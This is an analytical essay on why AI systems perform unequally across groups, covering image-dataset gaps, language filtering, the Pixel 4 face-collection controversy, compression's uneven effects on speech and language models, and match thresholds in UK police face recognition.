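Faces are an unusual case because the groups are visible in the picture. But even the look of a stove or a bar of soap depends on where people live and how much money they have. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 image models on two collections of mostly household photographs to see whether years of progress on ImageNet had helped everyone. DollarStreet has about 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six regions.

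Richards and colleagues compared how fast accuracy had risen on different tests. For each percentage point that models gained on ImageNet, they gained an average of 1.44 points on three other standard tests, which vary the original task with images such as sketches and unusual poses. The gain on DollarStreet, a set of household photographs, was only 0.53 points. Richards and colleagues report that progress on standard tests was up to 2.5 times progress on DollarStreet, although these two figures alone give a ratio of 2.7.

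The benefits were also uneven. On DollarStreet, accuracy rose on photographs from both Africa and Europe, but almost twice as fast on those from Europe, and the gap between the two more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because a model that recognises almost nothing cannot have a large gap. But the gap could have narrowed as models improved if accuracy had risen faster on the photographs from Africa.

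On GeoDE, unlike on DollarStreet, models improved at similar rates in each region, and the gap between Europe and Africa did not clearly widen or narrow. Even so, the best-performing model that learned from image captions had a regional gap of 6.5 points on GeoDE and 17.0 on DollarStreet. Both datasets therefore provide evidence that progress fails to remove regional gaps, but only DollarStreet suggests that it widens them.

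Some of the DollarStreet gap may come from the way the researchers scored the answers. Many of the models can only choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so someone had to match each DollarStreet label to one of these. "Washing clothes" became "washing machine", and "doing dishes" became "dishwasher". A model that correctly identified a plastic basin would get no credit. This tests the wrong task, and it would affect poorer households most. The matching cannot explain the whole gap, because the models trained on captions chose among DollarStreet's own labels and still had large gaps.

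Richards and colleagues then tried a repair that takes little computation. An image model turns a photograph into numerical features through many layers of calculation, and its last layer uses these features to choose a label. The researchers retrained only the last layer of one model on DollarStreet photographs. On DollarStreet photographs that the model had not seen, the regional gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5, and average accuracy rose from 23% to 77%. The rise is so large that some of the improvement must have come from learning how DollarStreet uses its labels. GeoDE is the better check because the model had not trained on any of its pictures. The gap there fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, again by about two-thirds.

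The retraining took five passes through the data and changed only one layer, so a team with suitable photographs could fit it into a short schedule. Getting photographs from homes in dozens of countries takes much longer, and a team would have to start well before its release date.

### Whether more data closes the gap

Even a very large training set can leave groups out, because developers filter the data they collect. Developers of vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text, collect billions of captioned images from the web, then often keep only pairs with English captions or pairs that another model rates as well matched. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) warns that the rating model may favor English captions. Discarding images with non-English captions also removes visual variety. For example, the stoves in those images tend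 to differ from the stoves in images with English captions.

Pouget and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured the effect of the English filter. They trained some models on English pairs only and others on pairs from the whole world, with the captions machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion pairs. The English-only models scored higher on ImageNet (70.4% against 68.2%) and about five points higher on COCO, another standard test with mostly Western pictures. They scored lower on recognising landmarks (43.8% against 49.5%), and one of them mislabelled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada.

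Accuracy also varied with income. The English-only models recognised 62.4% of the DollarStreet objects in the richest group of households and 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. With global data the gap was 27.4 points. Because ImageNet is unrepresentative, a developer who chose a filter by its ImageNet score would have missed this difference and picked the filter that served poor households worse, even without a deadline.

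The order of training also mattered. Models that began with global data and then trained briefly on English pairs could match the English-only models on the standard tests while keeping an advantage on the others. Starting with English data and adding global data afterwards did not let models catch up on cultural diversity, so a team that adds the missing data late may get only part of the benefit. The last-layer result from Richards and colleagues is more encouraging, but their model was retrained on the same kind of photographs as the test.

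In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, another Google DeepMind group, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), tested the effect of data quantity. They compared models trained on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion different image-text pairs, with the same total amount of computing. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion made no significant difference on the standard Western tests, but it helped with tasks that involve less common places and languages. One model's accuracy at guessing where a DollarStreet photograph came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and retrieval improved more for languages that are rare online than for common ones.

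A developer looking only at ImageNet might therefore stop collecting data just when more of it had begun to help other people. But knowing that a kitchen is in Malawi is different from recognising the stove in it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger dataset reduces differences in performance between groups, and their results by region on GeoDE support this, with the gap shrinking for all three sizes of model. The gap between rich and poor households on DollarStreet hardly changed:

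| Model size | Income gap, 10 billion pairs | Income gap, 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 29.9 points | 29.0 points |
| Medium | 29.8 points | 30.4 points |
| Large | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |

The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest, so a group's share of the data stayed about the same as the total grew. Telugu, a language with tens of millions of speakers in India, accounts for 0.036% of the pairs, or about 3.6 million out of 10 billion and 36 million out of 100 billion. The extra examples give a model more chance to learn rare words and objects, but the number of English examples also grows tenfold. When the researchers instead raised the share of each of seven rare languages to 1%, performance improved considerably on those languages and fell slightly on the common ones.

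*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) adds to the case for data. It compares many models on three benchmarks and finds that the size and quality of the training data are the best predictors of accuracy for the worst-served group. Larger models also do better when a test involves a simple bias, but that advantage fades when several biases combine, while the advantage of more data remains. Richards and colleagues had found no benefit from more data for regional gaps, but their error bars were too wide to be conclusive, and the two studies measured different kinds of failure.

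Making the model bigger is a less reliable remedy. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports results on celebrity faces for several model families from 2024 and 2025. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the accuracy gap between groups was 2.8 points for the smallest model, 25.3 for the middle one and 4.7 for the largest. In the LLaVA-1.6 family, the gap grew with every increase in size, from 5.9 points to 20.8. A company that checks one size of its model for performance gaps can't assume the next size up will have the same ones.

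Together, these studies suggest that more data helps most when examples of a group are rare but present, and that developers also need to change the mix of examples. Neither step helps much with things that hardly anyone has photographed and put online. Someone has to go out and collect those pictures.

### Collecting faces in a hurry

A company that collects faces to fill gaps in its data can harm the people it means to include. Raji and colleagues describe how IBM built a more diverse face dataset from Flickr photos. The owners had allowed others to reuse the photos, but neither they nor the people shown had agreed to take part in face recognition research. A start-up gained access to the faces of millions of Zimbabwe's citizens, through sources such as security cameras, in a deal with the country's government. Better representation in the data can also make surveillance of the people represented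 more effective.

In October 2019 the New York *Daily News* reported on how workers employed by the staffing firm Randstad had collected facial data for Google's Pixel 4, a phone that would unlock when it recognised its owner. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019), Google managers told them to look for people with darker skin who might want a $5 gift card, including students and homeless people. A former worker said supervisors had suggested homeless people because they were "the least likely to say anything to the media".

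Former workers also described deceiving people about the task. According to VICE News' *Google Is Investigating Why It Trained Facial Recognition on Dark-Skinned Homeless People*, they were told to call it a "selfie game" and, if someone asked whether the phone had been taking a video, to say that it hadn't really. Google told Gizmodo that it wanted a diverse sample to make the feature fair and secure. Both are good reasons, and a phone that failed to recognise dark-skinned owners would have been another example of the failures documented in *Gender Shades*.

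It is unclear how much a deadline contributed to this. Google was collecting the faces for an unreleased phone, but a contractor trying to keep costs down might have taken the same shortcuts with a year to spare. Telling people about the recording and its purpose would have taken longer and probably led more of them to refuse. The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4's facial recognition* (2019) reports that Google suspended the programme. The suspension also stopped the collection of faces that Google had said the feature needed.

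## How making a model smaller and cheaper can cost some groups more

Even if a company has collected suitable data and trained a model that works well for many groups, it may change the model before release. Each use of a large model costs money, and a model on a phone has to fit in limited memory and respond quickly. Developers therefore compress models, making them smaller or simpler while trying to keep their accuracy. They do this mainly because of scale pressure. Saving one cent per request is worth $10 a day to a clinic that makes 1,000 requests, but $1 million a day to a company that handles 100 million.

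### Three ways to compress a model

A neural network calculates its output using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that it learns during training. Pruning removes some of the weights, or whole layers of them. Quantization stores each weight less precisely. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values but a 4-bit weight can take only 16, so weights of 0.31 and 0.34 might both become 0.3. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Developers can combine these methods, for example by pruning a model and then training what is left to imitate the original.

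OpenAI sped up Whisper, its speech recognition model, by pruning it. According to the model card for *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, the company cut the part that writes out the text from 32 layers to 4, with "a minor quality degradation". The pruned model performs about as well as an earlier large version in most languages but worse in some, such as Thai and Cantonese, according to Wolfram's catalogue entry for it, *Whisper-V1 Multilingual Turbo*.

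### Why rare cases tend to suffer first

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, so common cases influence them most. One popular pruning method then removes the weights closest to zero. Most predictions barely change, but a few unusual cases may depend on those weights. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) offers a related explanation. Some groups have more cases near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. Pruning shifts the boundary slightly, and these cases are most likely to end up on the wrong side.

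Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, measured how unevenly compression affects accuracy across categories. When they removed 90% of the weights from networks trained on ImageNet, overall accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But 637 of the 1,000 object categories gained or lost significantly more than the average, and the losses were larger than the gains. Two kinds of 8-bit quantization had this effect on only 119 and 144 categories. Some of the affected photographs don't show a real loss, because people who examined a sample judged that about 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other photographs.

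*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examined how compression affects different groups of people. The networks were trained to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The error rate rose by about half, from 2.5% to 3.7%, among men not labelled "young", but by only 8% among men with that label.

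Whether the model worsened more for men or for women depends on the kind of error. The false positive rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, but the false negative rate rose by 8% for men and 40% for women. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both, so the experiment does not show that the model worsened more for men as a whole than for women.

### Racial gaps in speech recognition

Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. The best-known evidence of a racial gap is in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.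 If a WER above 50% makes a transcript useless, 23% of the Black speakers' recordings produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came from the acoustic models, which connect sounds to words. Vocabulary did not explain it, since the products' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words that each group used. Grammar did not seem to explain it either. The Black speakers' sentences were slightly easier for publicly available language models to predict, and the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Errors were more common among people who used more features of African American English. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, their median word error rate was 20%, close to the figures for white speakers in California.

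These errors can affect medical care. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a home health care study by Zolnoori and colleagues in which an Amazon service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Mistakes in medical dictation include wrong drug names and doses, as Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*.

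Newer and larger systems have not reliably closed such gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. The gap between the standard accent and the worst-served one shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight. Part of the explanation is that only 12 of the 61 tests in the developers' own reports took any account of varied accents. For one group of African speakers of English, Meta's MMS, which was designed to cover many more languages, had a word error rate 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports that tests of African American English have also continued to find uneven results.

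### Removing layers from a speech recogniser

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, September 2026) reported how pruning affects these gaps. In their system, a Whisper encoder turned sound into numerical features, a small "projector" converted the features into a form that a language model could use, and the language model wrote the transcript. They trained only the projector, using 100 hours of English that volunteers had read aloud for the public Common Voice collection.

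The researchers tested encoders with 12, 24 and 32 layers. They removed the top two layers from each and retrained the projector from scratch, then repeated this with four, six and eight layers removed. They selected models by overall word error rate (WER) alone, as developers usually do, and calculated the WER for each group only afterwards. The main test set was Fair-Speech, which Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*. It contains about 26,400 usable recordings of voice commands from 593 people in the United States.

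These are some of the WERs for the largest encoder:

| Speakers | Share of recordings | No layers removed | Two removed | Eight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| Native American | 17% | 21.5% | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Asian | 15% | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| Everyone, including other groups | 100% | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |
| Gap between Black and Asian speakers | | 13.5 points | 15.0 points | 24.5 points |

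The version with two layers removed was smaller and slightly more accurate overall, but it made more errors on Black speakers, who already had the highest error rate. They were the only group with a statistically significant increase. A developer who saw only the overall figures would choose this version.

Black speakers were also the largest group in the test, yet the weighted average still hid their loss. Their increase added about 0.27 points to that average, but the improvement for Native American speakers subtracted about 0.44.

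With six layers removed, the overall word error rate was 32.0%, within the 40% that the researchers treated as the limit for a usable system, but the rate for Black speakers was 42.8%. With eight removed, Black speakers had about 24 more errors per 100 words than before pruning, and Asian speakers about 13 more. Both groups' error rates had nearly doubled, so the ratio between them changed little, falling from 1.99 to 1.92. Whether pruning made the system more unequal therefore depends on whether inequality is measured by the difference between error rates or by their ratio. For someone dictating a message, the number of extra mistakes to correct probably matters more than the ratio.

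On Fair-Speech, the gap between men and women grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points, with men worse off. The gap between age groups narrowed, but only because errors rose more slowly for the oldest group, which had started with the most, than for the others.

### Why cheap retraining did not remove the gap

Developers can recover some of the lost accuracy with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a model's existing weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. Kolluri and colleagues applied it to the language model in their system. It lowered the error rate for every group in almost every version, except that the rate for Native Hawaiian speakers rose slightly when two layers or none had been removed from the encoder.

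Without pruning, LoRA lowered the word error rate (WER) by 2.6 points for Asian speakers and 2.8 for Black speakers. The gap between them hardly changed, but the ratio of Black to Asian speakers' WER rose from 1.99 to 2.20 because Asian speakers started at 13.7% and Black speakers at 27.2%, which made the Asian speakers' reduction proportionally larger. With eight layers removed, LoRA lowered the WER by 4.3 points for Asian speakers and only 1.7 for Black speakers, so the gap grew from 24.5 points to 27.1.

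The training data probably contributed to this. The researchers trained the extra weights on Common Voice without regard to group, and Metzger and colleagues cite audits showing that mainstream US English is by far its most common accent. Fine-tuning can narrow a gap if the data suits the group. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a dialect classifier to find recordings of African American English and fine-tuned a recogniser on them. Its WER for that dialect fell by 7.7% relative to the starting rate, and the gap with mainstream English fell by 38.9%.

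### How far the result can be trusted

The increase of 0.9 points for Black speakers is less certain than the researchers' p-value of 0.009 implies. They trained each version only once, and a different random starting point might have changed the result. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this problem by training 30 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning.

Kolluri and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty by resampling individual recordings, although each speaker had contributed about 45 on average. A system that performs poorly on someone's voice is likely to do so on most of that person's recordings, so the recordings are not independent evidence. Resampling whole speakers would have given a wider and more realistic margin of error. The increase in the gap from 13.5 to 24.5 points is much harder to attribute to chance, because the gap widened at every step.

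The largest encoder, before LoRA, was the only one whose average improved despite the harm. Removing two layers raised the aggregate WER from 20.4% to 22.7% for the medium encoder and from 26.8% to 37.6% for the small one, so a developer would have noticed the problem. A developer would also have noticed it in the largest encoder after LoRA, when removing two layers raised the aggregate from 17.7% to 18.9%.

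The results on other recordings were milder. With the largest encoder on Common Voice, speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents had 1.42 times the WER of US speakers before pruning and 1.39 times with eight layers removed, although the gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points. The ratio between Dutch speakers from Belgium and the Netherlands stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. Fair-Speech covers only some kinds of speech and speakers. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that it includes no children or old adults, whose error rates are likely to differ.

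Compression can even help the worst-served group. Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024), in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, tested 18 compression methods and settings on BERT, an early language model. Most compressed versions were less accurate than the full-size model for the worst-served group on two datasets, but more accurate on the third, where the task was to recognise toxic comments. Gee and colleagues suspect that the full-size model had learned quirks of the training comments that a smaller model could not learn. Their groups were kinds of text, such as toxic comments that mention a religion, so the result may not carry over to groups of speakers.

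### Compressed language models in different languages

Some of the largest differences appear between languages. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared compressed versions of several models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives its scores, in per cent, on an English knowledge test and a multilingual one:

| Version | English test | Multilingual test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 56.0 |
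| 4-bit quantization (AWQ method) | 61.2 | 54.2 |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ method) | 61.4 | 49.3 |
| Half the layers pruned, then distillation | 60.9 | 42.8 |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda method) | 40.6 | 40.7 |

The distilled model scores almost as well as the original on the English test but 13 points lower on the multilingual one. The two 4-bit versions have nearly the same English score but differ by five points on the multilingual test. Wanda pruning, by contrast, lowered the English score more than the multilingual one. A developer can't assume that a method will preserve English performance, or that two methods with equal English scores will perform equally well in other languages.

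Quantizing a model to fewer bits tends to do more damage. In *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025), 8-bit quantization changed accuracy by less than 0.3%, even in Kannada, an Indian language with little training data. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits lost 0.3 points of translation quality from French into English and 9.7 from Malayalam. At 3 bits, a measure of how badly a model predicts text rose to 1.35 times its original value for English and 4.37 times for Arabic in *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026). Factors other than the amount of training data also matter. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that one small model at 4 bits lost 8 points in Yoruba but only 1 in Swahili.

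*English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) explains how a model can lose a language when it is pruned. The pruned models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few. To decide which experts to delete, a developer runs sample text, usually in English, through the model and scores each expert on what it contributes. An expert that receives none of the sample text scores zero and is deleted first, even if the model needs it for Lithuanian. In the last layers, 55% to 72% of expert selections for Lithuanian text went to just eight experts, compared with 19% to 39% for English.

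Rasymas and Kvedaras used English samples to choose which quarter of the expert subnetworks to delete. Reading comprehension then fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In one case, Lithuanian accuracy dropped from 89.9% to 22.3%, about the level of guessing, while English accuracy was still 93.3%. Choosing the experts with Lithuanian text instead removed most of the loss, and English comprehension was on average 2.5 points better than with English samples.

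The fix used the same number of samples, so it would have taken little extra time once the team had some Lithuanian text. This suggests that haste alone does not explain failures of this kind.

A team that tests a smaller model in other languages can still miss lost abilities if it uses only multiple-choice questions. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights from a language model and asked it questions without answer choices. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Of the questions that the original model had answered correctly both with and without choices, the pruned model got 39% in Swahili and 12% in English right only when it was given the choices. A multiple-choice benchmark would count all of these as successes, but people who use a chatbot rarely give it answers to choose from.

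### A release check on worst-group error

A team could catch many of these failures by running the original and compressed models on the same test items and comparing the results for each group. Before seeing the results, it would set a maximum worst-group error and a maximum increase in error for any group. Suppose the limits for the speech recogniser were a WER of 30% and an increase of 0.5 points. The version with two layers removed would meet the first limit, with a worst-group error of 28.1%, but fail the second because the rate for Black speakers rose by 0.9 points.

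The second limit also protects groups that start out well served. With eight layers removed, the WER for Native Hawaiian speakers rose from 13.4% to 31.4%, yet they were never the worst-served group. The team would train each version several times and resample by speaker to avoid acting on chance differences. It should also require the upper end of each margin of error to fall within the limits. Otherwise, a group with very few speakers could pass because the test was too small to reveal a problem.

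If the test items have no group labels, the team can start by having people inspect the cases where the compressed and original models disagree, a method Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2020. In the celebrity photographs they studied, a disproportionate number of these cases had rare attributes. The method can reveal a group that nobody had thought to list, but only if the test includes some of its members.

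A compressed model that fails the check may need less pruning, more precise weights, or sample text from the group it serves badly. If there is no time for these changes and the product runs on the company's own servers, the team can launch on time with the original model and pay more to run it.

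## Match thresholds and false matches in police face recognition

Even when a team launches the original, uncompressed model, whoever runs it must decide how sure the system should be before it gives an answer. In face recognition, this setting is the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a possible match. Changing the threshold takes no new data or training, but it affects how many innocent people the police see as possible suspects and which groups those people come from. The best-documented example is the software that UK police use to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs.

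### How a face search works

A search starts with a picture of someone the police want to identify, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Software finds the face and turns it into a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. The software compares this list with the list for each photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. It then drops the photographs that score below the match threshold and ranks the rest to make the candidate list.

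Police call a face recognition search retrospective when it uses an existing picture. Live face recognition instead scans people as they pass a camera and compares them with a watchlist. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, describes the checks that should follow a retrospective search. A trained operator decides whether any of the candidates is the person in the picture. An investigating officer then reviews the operator's choice and must look for other evidence before acting on it.

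The search can fail in two ways. If the person is in the database, the software may not return them. If the person isn't in the database, any candidate it returns is someone else. Each failure has its own rate, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

$$\text{TPIR} = \frac{\text{searches that return the right person}}{\text{searches for people in the database}}$$

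$$\text{FPIR} = \frac{\text{searches that return anyone above the threshold}}{\text{searches for people not in the database}}$$

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives both rates for the police software, made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, mixed photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets with about 180,000 police custody photographs. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose reference photograph it had left out.

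With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and did so almost equally well for every group. This result covers only people who were in the database, but a buyer who saw nothing else would think the system nearly perfect and entirely fair. With no threshold, a search for someone not in the database also produces a list of candidates, all of them wrong.

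| Match threshold | TPIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would prevent 270 false results in every 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, but it would also lose 710 correct results in every 10,000 searches for people who are in it. Raising it only to 0.85 would prevent 250 of the false results and lose only 160 correct ones. The best setting depends on how many searches are for people in the database, and on how much worse it is to investigate an innocent person than to miss a guilty one.

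### Who gets the false matches

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Out of every 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, about 4 would return a false match if the subjects were white, 400 if they were Asian and 550 if they were Black. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

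Splitting the ethnic groups by gender changes the results again. The first two columns of figures below show false results per 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database. The last column shows misses per 10,000 searches for people who are.

| Group | False results at 0.80 | False results at 0.85 | Misses at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| White women | 10 | 0 | 790 |
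| Asian men | 530 | 40 | 100 |
| Asian women | 300 | 0 | 310 |
| Black men | 40 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Black women | 990 | 120 | 990 |
| Everyone | 270 | 20 | 810 |

The 5.5% figure for Black subjects combines very different rates for Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%). *Gender Shades*, which tested other companies' products, had found that gender classification worked worst for darker-skinned women.

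At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false matches for anyone, but its miss rates now differed by group. Among subjects who were in the database, it missed 13.1% of Black people, 8.7% of white people and 2.1% of Asian people. Black men had the highest miss rate, though the difference between them and Black women could be due to chance. Misses harm crime victims when the software fails to identify an offender, and they harm families when police are trying to identify missing or dead people.

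A single threshold produces different error rates for different groups when scores run higher for some groups than for others. Asian subjects had many false matches at 0.80 and few misses at 0.90, as one would expect if the software tends to give pairs of Asian faces high scores whether or not they show the same person. Moving the threshold doesn't change those scores, only which of the two errors they cause.

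Journalists reported that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio is much less certain than the existence of a large gap. The 0.04% for white subjects corresponds to about one search, so one more or one fewer false match would have changed the ratio greatly. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, giving a range of about 5% to 15%, and even the low end is far above the rate for white women.

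### From 401 volunteers to 19 million photographs

The volunteers supplied about ten photographs each, and most were good. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook blurred pictures. Stills from security cameras are often much worse, which can lower the score of a true match. The National Physical Laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images. Its TPIR figures are therefore probably too favourable for real searches.

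The FPIR figures are probably too favourable as well, because the real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, and each added photograph is another chance of a lookalike. At a threshold of 0.90, the test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 in 10,000.

The gap in false match rates between groups is harder to predict in a real search. The test database held about 30,000 photographs from each of the six groups in the table above. If the national database has the same mix as recent arrests of white, Black and Asian people, it contains roughly 13 million photographs of white men and 190,000 of Black women. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so a white man would have more than 400 times as many possible lookalikes as in the test, and a Black woman about six times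 as many. False matches would rise for both, but the ratio between their rates could be much smaller than in the test.

Who gets a false match also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory estimated false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as people arrested, while the database stayed balanced. Black women would make up about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of those wrongly ranked first. For Asian men the figures would be 7% and 27%, and for white men 69% and 29%.

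The overall FPIR would fall from 34% to 13% only because more of the searches would be for white men. Police who calculated a single rate from all their own searches would find the result reassuring, even though the rate had not fallen for any group.

A separate bias can enter when officers choose whom to search for. In 2025, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those South Wales officers chose for on-the-spot face checks, but about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

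A false match harms the person in the database whom the software names, not the unknown person in the picture. Only people the police have photographed can appear on the list of possible matches. Someone arrested by mistake can appear on it for years if the police keep the photograph.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023. It had draft findings of possible bias by March 2024, as the minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in *Police* (2026). The police response became public only in December 2025, when Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* described internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces.

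Police chiefs learned of the findings in September 2024. The council then ordered a higher threshold, which by its own account greatly reduced the bias by race, age and gender. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a "once effective tactic" returned "results of limited benefit". The council reversed the change the following month.

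The 56% and 14% figures count searches that returned anyone, right or wrong, so the fall does not show that the system lost three-quarters of its value. Suppose that police photographs were as good as the laboratory's and that the higher threshold worked like 0.90 in the test, finding 92% of the people in the database and giving no false matches. About 15% of searches must then have been for people in the database, since 92% of 15% is about 14%. Of the original 56%, about 15 points would have been searches that found the right person, and the other 41 would have been searches that returned only wrong people.

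If police photographs were much worse than that, many of the lost results could have been correct, because a true match from a blurred still often gets a low score. Forces could settle the question by counting how many candidates at each setting turned out to be the person in the picture. The percentages in the documents don't show whether the new setting removed a large number of false leads or disabled a useful tool.

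The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but it may be about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office states that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower.

The other clue comes from *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. It cites the police inspectorate's figure that 74% of the 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. If the inspectors counted the same way as the police council had, the match threshold is probably at least as permissive as it was before the change that was later reversed.

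In response to the disclosures, the Home Office said it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It also promised that "no further action would be taken without trained officers carefully reviewing results". Its summary of the test had described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". That wording fits the laboratory's finding that the gap depends on the threshold, but if the police use a threshold near 0.80, those circumstances include ordinary use.

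Oversight bodies complained that nobody had told them about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of it only a week or so before issuing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. According to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*, the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said that people in policing had known about the failures but not reported them.

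Police leaders had the test results broken down by group, knew how to reduce the gap, and had already done it. They reversed the change because it produced fewer leads, not because they were rushed, so more time for testing would not have changed the decision. This deliberate trade-off is better documented than most, since companies rarely leave a public record of what they gave up and why.

The software's continued use looks more like a result of slow purchasing than of a rushed launch. Cognitec released this version in 2020, and the police upgraded to it in 2021. Home Office tests the next year found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor but gave more false positives for women than for men, with differences between racial groups too. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that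 Cognitec has since released several updates, and that the company says these have greatly reduced bias. Slow purchasing also seems to be the problem in the Australian state of New South Wales, where police licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it, and stopped using it only in 2025.

Pressure to scale may have contributed. The Home Office commissioned the test alongside work to increase the number of searches significantly, and the police were running about 25,000 a month. A force that relies on the software for leads would lose more from a strict setting than one that uses it occasionally.

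It can make sense to use the lower threshold and have people remove the many false candidates, because each one may take an operator only a minute, while a missed match may leave a rapist free. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed London police's use of face recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". His objection has some legal force, because UK public bodies must consider how their decisions affect equality, a duty that the Court of Appeal enforced against South Wales Police in the 2020 Bridges case. But the police's argument depends mostly on how reliably officers reject the wrong faces.

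### How well human checks work

The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) to examine retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches, and the inspectorate published its findings on November 11, 2026. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Guardian coverage quoted by Bot Mutiny. Some did not make enough other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action.

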